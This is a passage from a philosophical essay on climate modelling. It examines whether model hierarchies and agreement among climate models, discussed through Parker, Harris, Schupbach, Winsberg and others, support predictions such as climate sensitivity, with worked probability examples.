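However, the levels are not independent. Manabe wrote his radiation code for a future global model, and Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy explain that he used the column model partly to try it out. A mistake in that code could have affected both models. GCMs also still calculate convection and clouds separately in each column of air, and Balaji and colleagues report that critics question this method because large cloud systems spread across many columns. Moving from a one-column model to a GCM does not test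 the method, because the GCM uses it in every column.

How much the overlap between simple and complex models matters depends on what they share. If they agree because they share the laboratory-tested physics of how gases absorb heat, that is no objection to the core claim. Shared code is more worrying, although many modelling groups have since written their own.

Agreement on a number can also be an accident. For clear skies, Manabe and Wetherald's model gave a sensitivity close to today's central estimate of 3°C. But Jeevanjee and colleagues note that the model left out the extra warming from changes in clouds and from melting ice and snow, and that errors in its radiation calculation happened to offset these omissions. The match was therefore not good evidence for 3°C.

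In other cases, people have adjusted the simple model to match. Many textbooks treat the atmosphere as a single layer that absorbs and emits heat perfectly and ignore convection, which gives a surface temperature of 303 K, 15 degrees too high. They then lower the layer's ability to absorb and emit until the model gives 288 K. As Jeevanjee points out, the model then no longer predicts anything. Climate scientists also use emulators, fast and simple models fitted to the output of GCMs, to explore many emission scenarios with little computation. An emulator that agrees with the GCM it was fitted to adds no more support than a second copy of that GCM would.

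The approach has helped least with climate sensitivity, on which the GCMs disagree most. Jeevanjee and colleagues describe studies in which simplifying the models did not reveal the source of the spread in sensitivity. The spread was just as large when modellers switched off the convection formulas and, separately, when they removed all the land. In one very simple model, of a patch of atmosphere with a uniform surface and no rotation, changing the size of the patch changed the sensitivity by a factor of two. In 2005 Held had called for a simple, widely shared model in which clouds respond to warming and affect radiation in turn. Twelve years later Jeevanjee and colleagues could find no such model, because there was no widely accepted simple approximation for clouds.

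They also warn that a result can hold throughout a hierarchy and still be wrong. Many GCMs do not let ozone respond to the climate, and many produce a second band of tropical rain that does not exist. In their view, confidence in a projection also requires an argument that the models are fit for the purpose and an understanding of the physical mechanism. Agreement between levels helps with understanding the mechanism in a way that agreement among GCMs does not. It supports the core claim better mainly because it identifies the few assumptions the claim needs, and there is strong evidence for those assumptions. For the size of the warming, the important assumptions are about clouds, which the simple models have not yet explained.

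### Choosing which models to build

Levins also argued that modellers cannot maximise generality, realism and precision at the same time. His complaints about giant models in biology apply to GCMs, which need data that nobody has, strain the fastest computers and are too complicated for anyone to follow. An energy balance model avoids these problems but cannot predict regional rainfall, such as Spain's. Climate scientists therefore need several kinds of model, and with limited money and staff they have to decide how many of each to build.

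Katzav and Parker (2015), in *The future of climate modeling*, compare three strategies. The first would pool international resources to build a few models with cells about a kilometre across, fine enough to simulate cloud systems directly. Its supporters also want to use these models for weather forecasts, which would test them frequently against observations. The second is Held's hierarchy. The third, a pluralist strategy, would build more varied GCMs, perhaps alongside models that rely mainly on patterns in past data.

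They expect the kilometre-scale models to improve predictions, but also to cost hundreds of millions of dollars and to deliver most of their benefit for policy only after decades. They think hierarchies would greatly improve understanding and somewhat improve prediction, at little extra cost. A pluralist strategy would somewhat improve understanding, prediction and estimates of uncertainty, and would cost more than hierarchies. They admit that these judgements are rough.

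Katzav and Parker doubt that understanding always builds up from simple systems to complex ones. Their example comes from biology, the field that Held admired. Knowing how a cell assembles a protein from genetic instructions does not fully explain the protein's final shape, because other molecules in the cell help it to fold. Similarly, a new process in a climate model could interact with the old ones, so modellers have to check at each level whether the earlier lesson still holds. In the sensitivity calculation, the lesson about the direction of the change carried over to the GCMs, but the value of about 2°C did not hold once clouds were added.

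Nobody knows the full range of possible models or how to sample it, which is a problem for the pluralist strategy. Data-driven models could still be a useful check, because they do not depend on the GCMs' equations. But they use much less physics, which is a reason to distrust them about a future unlike the past. Katzav and Parker reply that this difference from GCMs is easy to exaggerate, since modellers also adjust GCMs to fit data.

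Hierarchies and large comparisons of models also compete for researchers' time. *Model Diversity and Model Hierarchies*, an essay on a climate science blog, argues that cheap computing has encouraged researchers to set up a slightly different simple model for each study, which makes results hard to compare across studies. In comparison projects, it says, researchers look for what all the variants have in common, whereas a shared hierarchy lets them study a few models in depth. The essay recommends moving a little effort from comparisons to shared hierarchies. Pacchetti, Jebeile and Thompson (2024), in *For a Pluralism of Climate Modeling Strategies*, want a larger change, with funding spread more equitably across strategies instead of going mainly to ever more detailed GCMs.

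### Learning from models that contradict one another

Using many kinds of climate model means using some with contradictory assumptions. Some GCMs, such as the European Centre Hamburg Model, assume that air pressure exactly balances the weight of the air above, while others, such as the Goddard Earth Observing System Model, do not. Scientists use both kinds for the same purposes. The philosophers Târziu and Trpin conclude in *Learning Without Representation* that such models are better understood as informed guesses than as representations of the climate. Scientists learn by building them, comparing them and reorganising what they know when a model fails.

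Their main example is George Hadley's 1735 explanation of the trade winds. Hadley proposed that warm air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles, sinks and returns along the surface, and that the Earth's rotation deflects the moving air sideways. His model implied that surface winds in the northern middle latitudes should blow from the northwest, but nineteenth-century observers found that they blew from the southwest. William Ferrel and James Thomson then added forces that Hadley had left out, and arrived at a second loop of circulation outside the tropics. Hadley's model was wrong, but it had organised the problem well enough for others to improve on it.

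Târziu and Trpin likewise compare model hierarchies to a mathematician's habit of solving an easier version of a problem first. They also hold that an abstract model yields only what its builders put into it, which resembles Orzack and Sober's objection that comparing models adds no data.

Târziu and Trpin compare modellers to mapmakers who have never seen the land they are drawing. Three mapmakers produce different maps, each implying that it takes about a month to cross the land. On the first map the reason is the size of the country, on the second a mountain range and on the third a river. Târziu and Trpin use this example to show that a map can be useful without being accurate, but it also shows that agreement gives little support when the reasons conflict. The traveller would need other evidence to justify believing the estimate, and Târziu and Trpin suppose that the mapmakers have some.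 Agreement across the hierarchy of models for carbon dioxide gives stronger support, because the reason for the warming is the same at every level. Less heat escapes to space, and the surface has to warm until the balance returns.

Their conclusion also seems too sweeping. Two approximations can contradict each other and both be accurate enough for their purpose. The assumption about air pressure is false inside a thunderstorm but very nearly true of the average over a cell 100 kilometres wide, so the conflict between the two models is weak evidence that neither represents the atmosphere. The radiation code also seems to be more than a guess, because modellers can check it against laboratory measurements. A GCM may represent the absorption of heat well and clouds badly, so agreement between models may deserve more trust on some questions than on others.

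## The view that agreement among climate models proves little

GCMs represent the absorption of heat better than they represent clouds, but most of the predictions people want from them depend on both. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker examines what agreement adds to such predictions. She considers cases where today's models all indicate that an interesting hypothesis about future climate change is true, such as that summers in a certain region will be at least 3°C warmer by the 2080s. She asks whether it follows that the hypothesis is likely to be true, that scientists should be significantly more confident of it than they were, or that their claim to have evidence for it is more secure. Parker works out what each inference would require and concludes that agreement among today's models does not justify any of them, which she calls "disappointing".

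### Whether an agreed prediction is likely to be true

Orzack and Sober doubted that comparing models could confirm anything, but they allowed one exception. If we know that one model in a group is true, then any result that every model in the group implies is also true, even if we can't tell which one is true. Climate scientists can't use this argument in this form, because every GCM contains falsehoods.

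Parker weakens it in two places. A model need not be true, only adequate for the question, meaning good enough to indicate correctly whether this particular hypothesis holds. And scientists need not be certain that the ensemble contains an adequate model, as long as it probably does. Let A be the statement that at least one model in the ensemble is adequate. If A is true and every model indicates the hypothesis H, then H is true. So

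P(H | agreement) ≥ P(A | agreement).

If A is likely given that the models agree, H is at least as likely. The models do not have to be independent, because ten near-copies of a poor model do not weaken the inference if the eleventh model is adequate.

It is hard to show that A is likely. One way would be to design an ensemble to cover the plausible ways of representing the climate. Today's multi-model ensembles are ensembles of opportunity, which nobody designed to do this. If every modelling centre leaves out the same important process, the ensemble may contain no adequate model. Running one GCM many times with different parameter values would not add the missing process.

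The other way is to point to a good record. Weather forecasters can do this because an ensemble of weather models produces a new forecast every day. They can count how often the observed temperature fell within the range of the forecasts, and if it did on 95 of the last 100 days, they have some reason to trust the range for tomorrow. Climate scientists cannot check a prediction about the 2080s until the 2080s, and by then greenhouse gas concentrations may be well outside the range for which there are good measurements. Simulations of the past are a weaker test, because modellers may have tuned their models to fit the past record.

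### Whether agreement should raise confidence much

Agreement among models greatly raises the probability of a prediction only if the likelihood ratio is large, so the models must be unlikely to agree on the prediction if it is false. Parker does not think scientists can say this about today's models, which may share errors.

A short calculation shows how much a shared error can matter. Let s be the probability that, if H is false, an error common to all the models would make every one of them indicate H anyway. The probability of agreement if H is false is then at least s, and the probability of agreement if H is true is at most 1. So

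likelihood ratio ≤ 1/s.

If s is 0.2, the ratio cannot exceed 5, however many models there are. A scientist who began with a probability of 20 percent for H (odds of 1 to 4) could reach at most about 56 percent (odds of 5 to 4). Ten fully independent models raised the same starting probability above 99 percent. Nobody knows the value of s for a real prediction, which is a large part of Parker's complaint.

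In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published a jury theorem that seems to offer a way to get more reliable judgments from a group than from its members. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, Condorcet's theorem applies when a group chooses between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. If the voters are competent, meaning that each is right more often than not, and independent of one another, then the majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

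Take eleven independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from eleven. With 101 such judges it would be about 98 percent. But if ten of the eleven judges simply copy the other one, the majority is right exactly when that judge is, and the figure stays at 60 percent. Suppose instead that the judges form three camps, of four, four and three, and that everyone in a camp votes the same way. Any two camps make a majority, so the group does no better than three independent judges, who are right about 65 percent of the time.

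Climate models are not independent of one another, and attempts to measure their overlap have found it to be considerable. Parker also cites work by Krishna Ladha, who extended the theorem to voters whose errors are correlated. In his version, the majority can still do better than a single voter, but only if the correlation is low enough. Nobody can check whether the models' errors meet that condition for a prediction about the 2080s.

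The premise about competence is just as important. If each of the eleven judges is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 25 percent of the time, and adding more judges makes it less reliable still. Climate models surely do better than a coin toss on whether the planet will warm, but it is much less clear whether they do so on the direction of a change in rainfall over one river basin.

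The theorem also suggests a reason to be suspicious of complete agreement among models. Eleven independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time would be unanimous only about once in 270 cases. If a group of models is unanimous far more often than that, its members must be more competent than these judges or less independent, and counting votes won't show which.

The same difficulty arises outside climate science. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence premise, and that this premise is responsible for the theorem's misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They prove a revised version with more defensible premises, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. If that carries over to climate models, adding models would make the group more likely to be right, but no number of models would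 guarantee it.

A third way to argue for greater confidence is to treat the models as a random sample, as a pollster treats voters. In the simplest version, each model's result is the true value plus a random error, and the errors average out to zero. If the models typically miss by 1°C, the average of n models typically misses by 1/√n °C, which is 0.2°C for 25 models and 0.1°C for 100. If this were right, scientists could find the climate sensitivity as precisely as they liked just by building more models, which nobody believes. If all the models also share an error b, their average settles on the true value plus b, and adding models makes the average look more precise without removing b.

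Parker objects that today's models are not a random sample from a well-defined population of models. The pollster's reasoning depends on choosing voters at random, and modelling centres chose their models very differently.

### Whether agreement would otherwise be a coincidence

Many people trust agreement for a simpler reason than any of these. Kuorikoski and colleagues, borrowing from the philosopher William Wimsatt, write that it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if independent methods reached the same conclusion and it did not correspond to something real.

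Kuorikoski and colleagues apply the idea to economic models of why industry clusters in one region. Paul Krugman's model, the best known, assumes for convenience that part of any shipped good melts away on the journey like an iceberg. Later models replaced this assumption with transport costs that rise steadily, and also changed the formula for consumer demand. Industry still clustered when transport was cheap, firms had market power and large-scale production saved money. Kuorikoski and colleagues infer that the clustering does not depend on the iceberg assumption.

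For independence, they require that a modeller have no positive reason to think that if one false assumption causes a certain error, the assumption that replaces it does so too. They claim only that the method leaves the modeller "just a little bit more certain" that a supposedly harmless detail is harmless. They also mention a case of Wimsatt's in which the method failed. Several different evolutionary models agreed that selection between groups of organisms has no effect, but Wimsatt traced this result to a hidden bias against such an effect that all the models shared.

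Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that the appeal to coincidence works for instruments but not for models. Suppose you weigh yourself on several scales from different manufacturers, and they all show 300 pounds. If you do weigh 300 pounds, the agreement is no coincidence, because your weight caused all the readings, whereas a wrong figure would require several unrelated faults to produce the same error. But future rainfall does not cause a model's output, so even if the models are right about it, we still need to explain why models with different false assumptions all reached the right answer.

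Even scales can agree and be wrong if you wear a heavy coat each time, because every scale will accurately show the combined weight of you and the coat. Harris points out that the standard proof that agreement among instruments raises confidence, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, assumes that unreliable instruments give random readings, so it does not cover those that accurately measure the wrong thing. Models that all leave out the same process are more like the scales with the coat than like randomly faulty scales.

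Her main criticism is of the independence condition. Kuorikoski and colleagues want the models' results to be independent once we take it as given that the result is true in the real world. Harris replies that they cannot be, because the models share a core. Return to the poison that kills both a pest and its predators. Suppose a biologist knows that the poison has increased the pest in real fields, but not why. She thinks it equally likely that the core of the predator–prey models yields this result and that it does not. If it does, each model that contains the core will give the result with probability 0.9, and if it does not, with probability 0.1. At the start she should expect any one model to give the result with probability

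0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

Now she runs one model and it gives the result. The probability that the core yields it rises to 0.9, so for the next model she should expect

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

She learned a good deal about the second model from the first, even though she already knew that the result was true in the fields. By contrast, once you know your weight, reading one scale gives you no new information about what another will show.

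Harris then tries to repair the argument by taking as given that the increase in the pest depends on the core in the real world, rather than taking the result as given. The biologist would then expect every model with the core to give the result, and one success would hardly change her expectations about the next. The repair also fails if the models share other assumptions, as they nearly always do, because a success with a shared assumption makes success more likely in the next model that contains it. The models may also use rival formulas, for instance for how fast predators catch prey. If at most one formula can be adequate, success with one is a reason to doubt the others.

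That last point seems weaker than the rest. A formula can predict the number of prey poorly and still give the right direction of change, so one formula's success need not count against its rival on a question about direction.

Others had already objected that models are rarely independent enough, and Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) answered them in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*. One of their examples, which Harris discusses, is a predator–prey model that replaces the equations for whole populations with rules for how individual animals behave. It has the same core but makes convenient assumptions of a different kind. Harris allows that independence might be plausible in such a case, but thinks such cases are too rare to justify the usual practice. Among climate models, an energy balance model and a GCM come closer to such a case than two GCMs do.

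Harris has shown that in most cases the argument from agreement cannot rely on the models being independent, but this does not show that dependent models give no support. Independence is enough for a second agreeing result to add support, but Dethier has argued, in reply to critics of robustness, that some support may remain without it. Harris also allows that the objection about coincidence can be met if someone can explain why, in a given case, the models should agree when the conclusion is true. Such an explanation exists for carbon dioxide and warming, since the models contain laboratory-tested physics that also operates in the real atmosphere, but there is often no comparable explanation for rainfall in one region.

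### Whether the models count as varied evidence

Lloyd defended agreement by appealing to variety of evidence, and in 2012 the philosopher James Justus tried to state that appeal precisely. He used a result from another philosopher, Branden Fitelson. If two pieces of evidence each support a hypothesis, and neither changes how much support the other gives, then together they support it more than either does alone. Justus treated two GCMs as the pieces of evidence and the greenhouse core, C, as the hypothesis.

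The substitution breaks down at once. Each GCM contains C because its builders put it there, and a model cannot confirm an assumption merely by including it. Two GCMs also contradict each other, so they cannot both be true. The probability of C given both models would be

P(C and GCM₁ and GCM₂) / P(GCM₁ and GCM₂) = 0/0,

which has no value.

Harris agrees that treating models as evidence makes no sense, but suggests treating their results as evidence instead. Two models can contradict each other and still both produce a warming of 0.8°C over the twentieth century, so the division by zero no longer arises. For that figure to support C, it would at least have to match observations, as Lloyd requires. However, Fitelson's result also requires that neither piece of evidence affects the support the other gives, and Harris sees no reason to assume this of models that share simplifications and omissions.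 The repair therefore makes the appeal to variety coherent, but leaves it with the same problem as the argument from coincidence. The appeal also concerns the models' core, and can't be extended to a prediction for the 2080s, which has no observations to match.

### Whether the claim to have evidence is more secure

Agreement might also be useful without making a hypothesis more probable. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes how strong evidence is from how secure the claim about it is. Evidence is strong if it clearly indicates that a hypothesis is correct. The claim to have such evidence is secure if it would still hold even when one of the assumptions behind it turned out to be false.

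A second test can make the claim more secure by supporting an assumption behind the first test, or by serving as a backup if that assumption fails. Staley compares this to an engineer with more material than a bridge's pilings require. The engineer can use the surplus to reinforce the pilings or to build extra ones that will hold the bridge up if the others give way.

Staley's examples of failure involve particle detectors. Two detectors of different designs are placed so that a particle passing through one will almost certainly pass through the other, and both give a signal. If the second is so noisy that it signals half the time when there is no particle, its signal is no evidence that the first is reliable. In another case, both detectors rely on the same shielding to keep out stray radiation. If the shielding leaks, they will signal together even though neither has detected the particle.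 He proposes checking that the detectors stop agreeing when the particle is absent.

The twentieth-century runs that included only natural causes are a partial version of this check, since the warming late in the century did not appear in them. But they show only how the models respond to greenhouse gases, and cannot show whether the models would still agree on a prediction about regional rainfall if it were false.

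Parker applies Staley's idea to predictions. Suppose a scientist claims that one model's output is good evidence for a hypothesis H. This claim assumes that the model is adequate for the question. A second model that agrees can back up the claim only if its output would still be good evidence if that assumption were false. The second model must therefore be good enough to provide evidence on its own, and it must not depend on whatever was wrong with the first. Because today's models have so much in common, Parker does not accept that their agreement makes the claim more secure.

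This may be too strict for some errors. A GCM with a different cloud formula gives some protection against a mistake found only in the first model's formula, provided that its own output has some value as evidence. But if both models leave out the same process, the second gives no protection against that mistake, which is the kind that agreement is most likely to hide.

### How far the conclusion reaches

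Parker concludes that certain things "cannot be inferred" from agreement among today's models, at least by the arguments she considers. She does not say that the agreed predictions are false or improbable, and a scientist with other grounds for a prediction can keep the confidence those grounds justify. Her conclusion also allows a small increase in confidence, since she denies only a significant one. On this point she is not far from Lehtinen, who defends agreement but expects it to give modest support.

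Her argument also does not count against the core climate claims, such as the claim that carbon dioxide warms the surface, because she does not dispute the support they have from outside the GCMs.

Her conditions also show what would make agreement informative. Modellers would have to design an ensemble to cover the plausible ways of representing the climate, or have a record of its success on similar predictions. Without either, they would need reason to think that the models would probably disagree if the prediction were false, or that they do not share the assumptions most likely to be wrong.

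Including more ways of representing clouds and rainfall makes an ensemble more likely to contain an adequate model, but it also makes the models less likely to agree. The models in such an ensemble would probably still agree that added carbon dioxide warms the surface, because that result holds even in models without clouds. They might well disagree on how much drier a particular region will become.

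## The view that agreement supports a claim by ruling out rival explanations

The arguments from coincidence and from variety both face the problem that climate models are not independent. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), the philosopher Jonah Schupbach argues that getting the same result from another experiment or model supports a claim if it rules out some other explanation of that result. He thinks independence is the wrong thing to look for, because two almost identical methods can rule out a rival explanation if they differ in the respect that matters to that explanation.

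### Brown's moving grains

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw through a microscope that pollen grains in water kept moving. He checked that currents and evaporation were not responsible. The pollen came from *Clarkia pulchella*, whose grains are unusually large and cylindrical, so he suspected that the motion was peculiar to that plant. But pollen from other plants, with grains of other shapes, moved too. The cause could still have been a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in all living matter, but when Brown powdered various minerals and a fragment of the Sphinx, those grains also moved.

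Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. In 1905 Albert Einstein explained the motion as the effect of molecules moving in the liquid. Jean Perrin, who measured Avogadro's number, cited the long series of experiments as evidence for Einstein's explanation.

Brown's experiments were far from independent, because he tested both pollen and minerals in water, and a fault in the way he suspended the grains could have misled him both times. Yet the minerals clearly strengthened the case. Movement in a single mineral was enough to rule out the vital-force explanation, which predicts that mineral grains would stay still. Testing another hundred species of pollen would not have helped rule it out, since it predicts that they would all move.

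### The conditions for support

Suppose several methods have given the same result, and scientists want to support a claim, H. Schupbach proves that H becomes more probable when a new method also gives that result, provided certain conditions hold. H and a rival claim, H′, must both explain the earlier results. They must also compete, so that someone who accepts H′ no longer has any reason from those results to accept H. Finally, H must strongly predict that the new method will give the same result, and H′ must strongly predict that it won't.

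To make "strongly" precise, he uses a measure of explanatory power that he developed with Jan Sprenger. The power of a hypothesis h to explain a piece of evidence e is

ℰ(e, h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)].

The power of h to explain e equals 1 if h makes e certain, 0 if e has no bearing on h, and −1 if h makes e impossible. Given the earlier results, the power of H to explain the new result and the power of H′ to explain its absence must both be close to 1.

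Suppose that after the pollen experiments a physicist gives moving molecules a probability of 30 percent, a vital force 50 percent, and all other explanations, such as a shaking table, 20 percent. For simplicity, she assumes that only one is true. Molecules and a shaking table would both make mineral grains move, while a vital force would not. When the grains move, she rules out the vital force and scales the remaining 50 percent up to 100, which gives molecules 60 percent and the other explanations 40 percent. If the grains had stayed still, the probability of molecules would have been zero, so the power of molecules to explain the movement is (0.6 − 0)/(0.6 + 0) = 1.

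The gain depends on how probable she thought the rival was. If she had given the vital force only 5 percent and the other explanations 65 percent, her confidence in molecules would have risen from 30 to about 32 percent. The other explanations gain in the same proportion as molecules, so ruling out a rival does not show which of the remaining explanations is true. Brown ruled out several causes, but nearly 80 years passed before Einstein supplied the right one.

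Molecules and a vital force could have been moving the pollen together, but Schupbach counts them as competitors because either is enough to explain the motion. Someone who already believed in the vital force had no reason to infer moving molecules from the pollen. Once experiments with minerals had ruled out the vital force as the general explanation, the earlier pollen experiments also began to support the molecular explanation.

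A new method can also count against a claim. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped membranes called mesosomes. Biologists later found that these appeared with some ways of preparing the samples but not others, and concluded that the preparation was producing them.

### Winsberg's application to climate models

Schupbach says his account works equally well for models. He thinks the predator–prey model with hiding places for prey rules out a rival explanation of the Volterra principle, much as it does under Lehtinen's second rule.

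The philosopher Eric Winsberg applied the account to climate models in *Philosophy and Climate Science* (2018), and Harris (2025) quotes his example in *Robustness Reexamined*. A climate model gives an ECS above 2°C, which may be correct or may be an artefact of the model's large grid cells. The modeller can halve the cell size and rerun the model, then repeat this. If the result stays the same, the cell size is much less likely to be responsible. The cloud parameterization might still be the cause, so the modeller replaces it with a rival one. Winsberg says that deciding how many cloud parameterizations are enough takes difficult judgement.

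Harris thinks the cloud test matters more in practice, because modellers often lack the computing power for a finer grid. Halving the width of every cell quadruples the number of columns the computer has to process.

Lehtinen objects that Schupbach's account requires near-certainty about what the new method will show. He thinks such certainty is plausible only when the change is so small that nobody expected it to matter, and a new cloud scheme is not a small change. But a weaker prediction can still give support. Suppose H and H′ start out equally probable, and the new model would give the result with probability 0.8 under H and 0.3 under H′. Getting the result then raises the probability of H from 50 to about 73 percent. This support follows from the ordinary likelihood ratio, although Schupbach's proof does not cover the case because H's explanatory power is only about 0.5.

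*The Epistemology of Climate Models* (Rostøl 2023) explains that Winsberg was more cautious about a real ensemble. The models that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used in its 2013 report gave ECS values between 2.1 and 4.7°C. The true value may lie in that range, or it may lie outside because all the models make the same kind of mistake, most likely about clouds. In both cases, another model of the same type would probably give a value in that range. A good match with past temperatures does not show which is true either, because errors that have cancelled out so far may not cancel out in a warmer climate.

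Winsberg therefore adds evidence from outside the models. In *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science*, he holds that simulations and real-world data have together narrowed estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), and that each line of evidence adds support when it rules out a plausible alternative.

In a master's thesis, Rostøl replies that the models can give some support by themselves if the rival explanation is less ambitious. The rival she considers is that the models give values in this range because of the particular strengths of their feedbacks, the responses of clouds, water vapour and ice that change λ. She compares two models, MIROC5 and CCSM4. The response of clouds lowers λ by 0.1 watts per square metre per degree in MIROC5 and raises it by 0.4 in CCSM4. Clouds therefore add to the warming in MIROC5 and resist it in CCSM4, yet the two models have similar sensitivities,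 2.7 and 2.9°C.

This comparison counts against the idea that one particular cloud response is needed. But the range comes from the models' own results, so a model with an ECS of 1.8°C would have widened the range instead of counting against it. Winsberg's first example is a better test, because a model can fail to give an ECS above 2°C. Ruling out Rostøl's less ambitious rival explanation also doesn't remove the original worry, since models with different cloud responses could all be wrong about clouds.

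### Harris's objection

Harris accepts that Schupbach's account fits Brown's experiments, but argues that it does not carry over to models like Winsberg's. Her reason, as in her earlier argument about scales, is that the real climate does not cause a model's output. Moving molecules can explain why the grains move, but the claim that ECS is above 2°C cannot by itself explain why two models give that result.

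Harris compares this with a news report. An event explains why a report of it appeared only if the reporting was also reliable. Likewise, the target hypothesis has to be that ECS is above 2°C and that both models are adequate for finding out whether it is. Schupbach had done something similar in the predator-prey case, where he combined the Volterra principle with the hypothesis that the model is accurate. Harris adds an account of what including such a hypothesis requires.

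She also requires that the models are not adequate by luck. A medical model might assume that the liver breaks down a drug when the kidneys do, and still predict the right concentration in the blood. If the target hypothesis only combined a claim about the climate with a claim that the models are adequate by luck, evidence for one claim would not support the other.

Harris can think of only one plausible rival, which is that the result depends on an assumption in the first model, so a model with a different assumption would not give it. She then considers two models with incompatible cloud schemes. A scientist might believe that at most one can be adequate without luck, in which case the target hypothesis has a probability of zero. Or the scientist might believe that the schemes are alike in every way that matters, so both models are adequate or neither is. Harris argues that this scientist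 must also expect both models to give the same result, which leaves no rival that predicts a disagreement.

She illustrates both situations with a murder investigation. In Room A, at most one person saw the murder, and everyone else can only guess or lie. If two people name the same suspect, the detective knows they cannot both be witnesses. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so the detective learns nothing from the second answer after hearing the first.

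Agreement in Room A can still support a claim about who is guilty. Suppose the room contains four people. Exactly one is a witness, who tells the truth, and the others guess independently among four equally likely suspects. After one person names the first suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty is about 44 percent. A second matching answer raises it to about 63 percent, a third to about 81 percent, and a fourth to 100 percent, because one of the four is the witness. Schupbach's account does not explain this support, since the four people cannot all be witnesses.

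Harris suggests that agreement among models might sometimes work this way. The more models agree, the more likely it may be that at least one of them is adequate. This is close to Parker's first argument and has the same weakness, since climate scientists have no assurance that their ensemble contains an adequate model.

### The scientist who is unsure

Climate scientists often do not know in advance whether the difference between two cloud schemes affects the result they care about. Harris treats them as uncertain which of her two situations they are in, like a detective who does not know which room she has entered. In Room A, the two people who agree cannot both be witnesses, and in Room B, the second answer cannot help. Harris concludes that because Schupbach's account fails in each room, it also fails for the detective who does not know which one she is in.

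This conclusion does not follow. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and you do not know which. One of the two outcomes has probability zero, but until you know which one, you should give heads and tails 50 percent each. Likewise, a scientist who is unsure whether the difference between the schemes matters can give some probability to both the target hypothesis, which may be true if the difference is irrelevant, and the rival, which may be true if it matters.

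Suppose that one model has given an ECS above 2°C, and a scientist then runs a second model that also gives an ECS above 2°C. The table shows one way she might divide her probabilities before and after running the second model.

| Possibility | Before the second run | After the second run |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is irrelevant and both models are adequate (the target) | 30% | 43% |
| The difference is irrelevant and neither model is adequate | 20% | 29% |
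| The difference matters and the second model gives 2°C or less (the rival) | 30% | 0% |
| The difference matters but the second model still gives more than 2°C | 20% | 29% |

The target predicts agreement and the rival predicts disagreement, so Schupbach's conditions hold and agreement makes the target more probable. If ECS has an even chance of being above 2°C under each of the other three possibilities, the probability of that claim rises from 65 to 71 percent. Similarly, a second matching answer gives the unsure detective more support because it makes it more likely that she is in Room B, where both people could be witnesses.

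Harris's objection works only against scientists who are already sure whether the difference between the models matters. She could reply that a scientist without good reason to think the difference is irrelevant would have to regard it as luck if both models were adequate, so the target would have a probability of zero even for an unsure scientist. Harris does say that what counts as luck depends partly on what the scientist knows. But she also says that the account requires only that the scientist can give some probability to both models being adequate without luck, and a scientist who thinks the difference may be irrelevant can do that.

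The step from the target hypothesis to the climate has a different problem. Harris assumes that whatever supports the target hypothesis also supports each part of it, including the claim that ECS is above 2°C, but this is not always true. Suppose the scientist believes that if the models disagreed, there would be a 90 percent chance that ECS was above 2°C, because she trusts the first model more. With the other numbers unchanged, agreement still raises the probability of the target hypothesis from 30 to 43 percent, but lowers the probability that ECS is above 2°C from 77 to 71 percent. Ruling out a rival supports a claim about the climate only if the claim was less likely under that rival than under the remaining possibilities.

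### When models differ in many ways at once

Ryan O'Loughlin made a milder criticism in 2021, which Harris summarises. He accepts that modellers could in theory rule out rival explanations in the way Winsberg describes, but says that in practice they do not. Existing GCMs differ in their grids, their parameterizations and the processes they include, all at the same time, so comparing two of them does not isolate any particular rival explanation. MIROC5 and CCSM4, for example, differ in their water vapour feedback as well as their clouds.

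Two models that differ in ten ways and still agree do not necessarily rule out ten suspected errors, because the effects of the differences can cancel. Suppose that in one model F is 4 and λ is 1.6, which gives an ECS of 2.5°C. A second model has a cloud scheme that raises λ by 0.5, which alone would lower ECS to 4/2.1, or about 1.9°C. But the second model also treats sea ice differently, which lowers λ by 0.5 and brings ECS back to 2.5°C. The models agree that ECS is above 2°C, although changing only the cloud scheme would have put it below 2°C.

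Unlike Harris's objection, this one has a practical remedy. Modellers can list the specific sources of error that might have produced a result. For an ECS above 2°C, the list might include the cell size, the cloud and convection schemes and the treatment of sea ice. Starting with one GCM, they would change one item at a time, and then some together in case they interact. Frierson and colleagues did the first part of this when they tried three convection formulas in the same simple model.

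An ensemble of this kind could look less varied than today's collections of GCMs. Harris points out that two models that are mostly alike but differ over clouds may cover more of the important uncertainty than two models that differ widely in unimportant ways.

Modellers cannot use standard GCMs to test the assumptions that those models all share, such as the column-by-column treatment of convection. They would need a different kind of model, such as one with kilometre-wide cells, or observations that bear directly on the question. The list also leaves out errors that nobody has thought of. If such an error would produce the same result in every version of the model, each successful test makes the error more probable, just as the movement of the minerals made it more probable that the table was shaking.

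## The view that partly dependent models can still confirm

Corey Dethier accepts much of what critics say about how much climate models have in common, but argues that their agreement can support a claim even if they are not independent. The models only have to be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false, and he thinks that models with a good deal in common can meet this condition. In his view, philosophers have found agreement disappointing mainly because they have applied it to the wrong kind of question.

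### One rule for models and experiments

In 2022 Dethier argued that probability theory has no separate rule for models, so he treated a radar gun and a model of free fall alike. Agreement between two models would support a claim as much as agreement between two thermometers if the models were as likely as the thermometers to agree when the claim was true, and as likely as them to agree when it was false.

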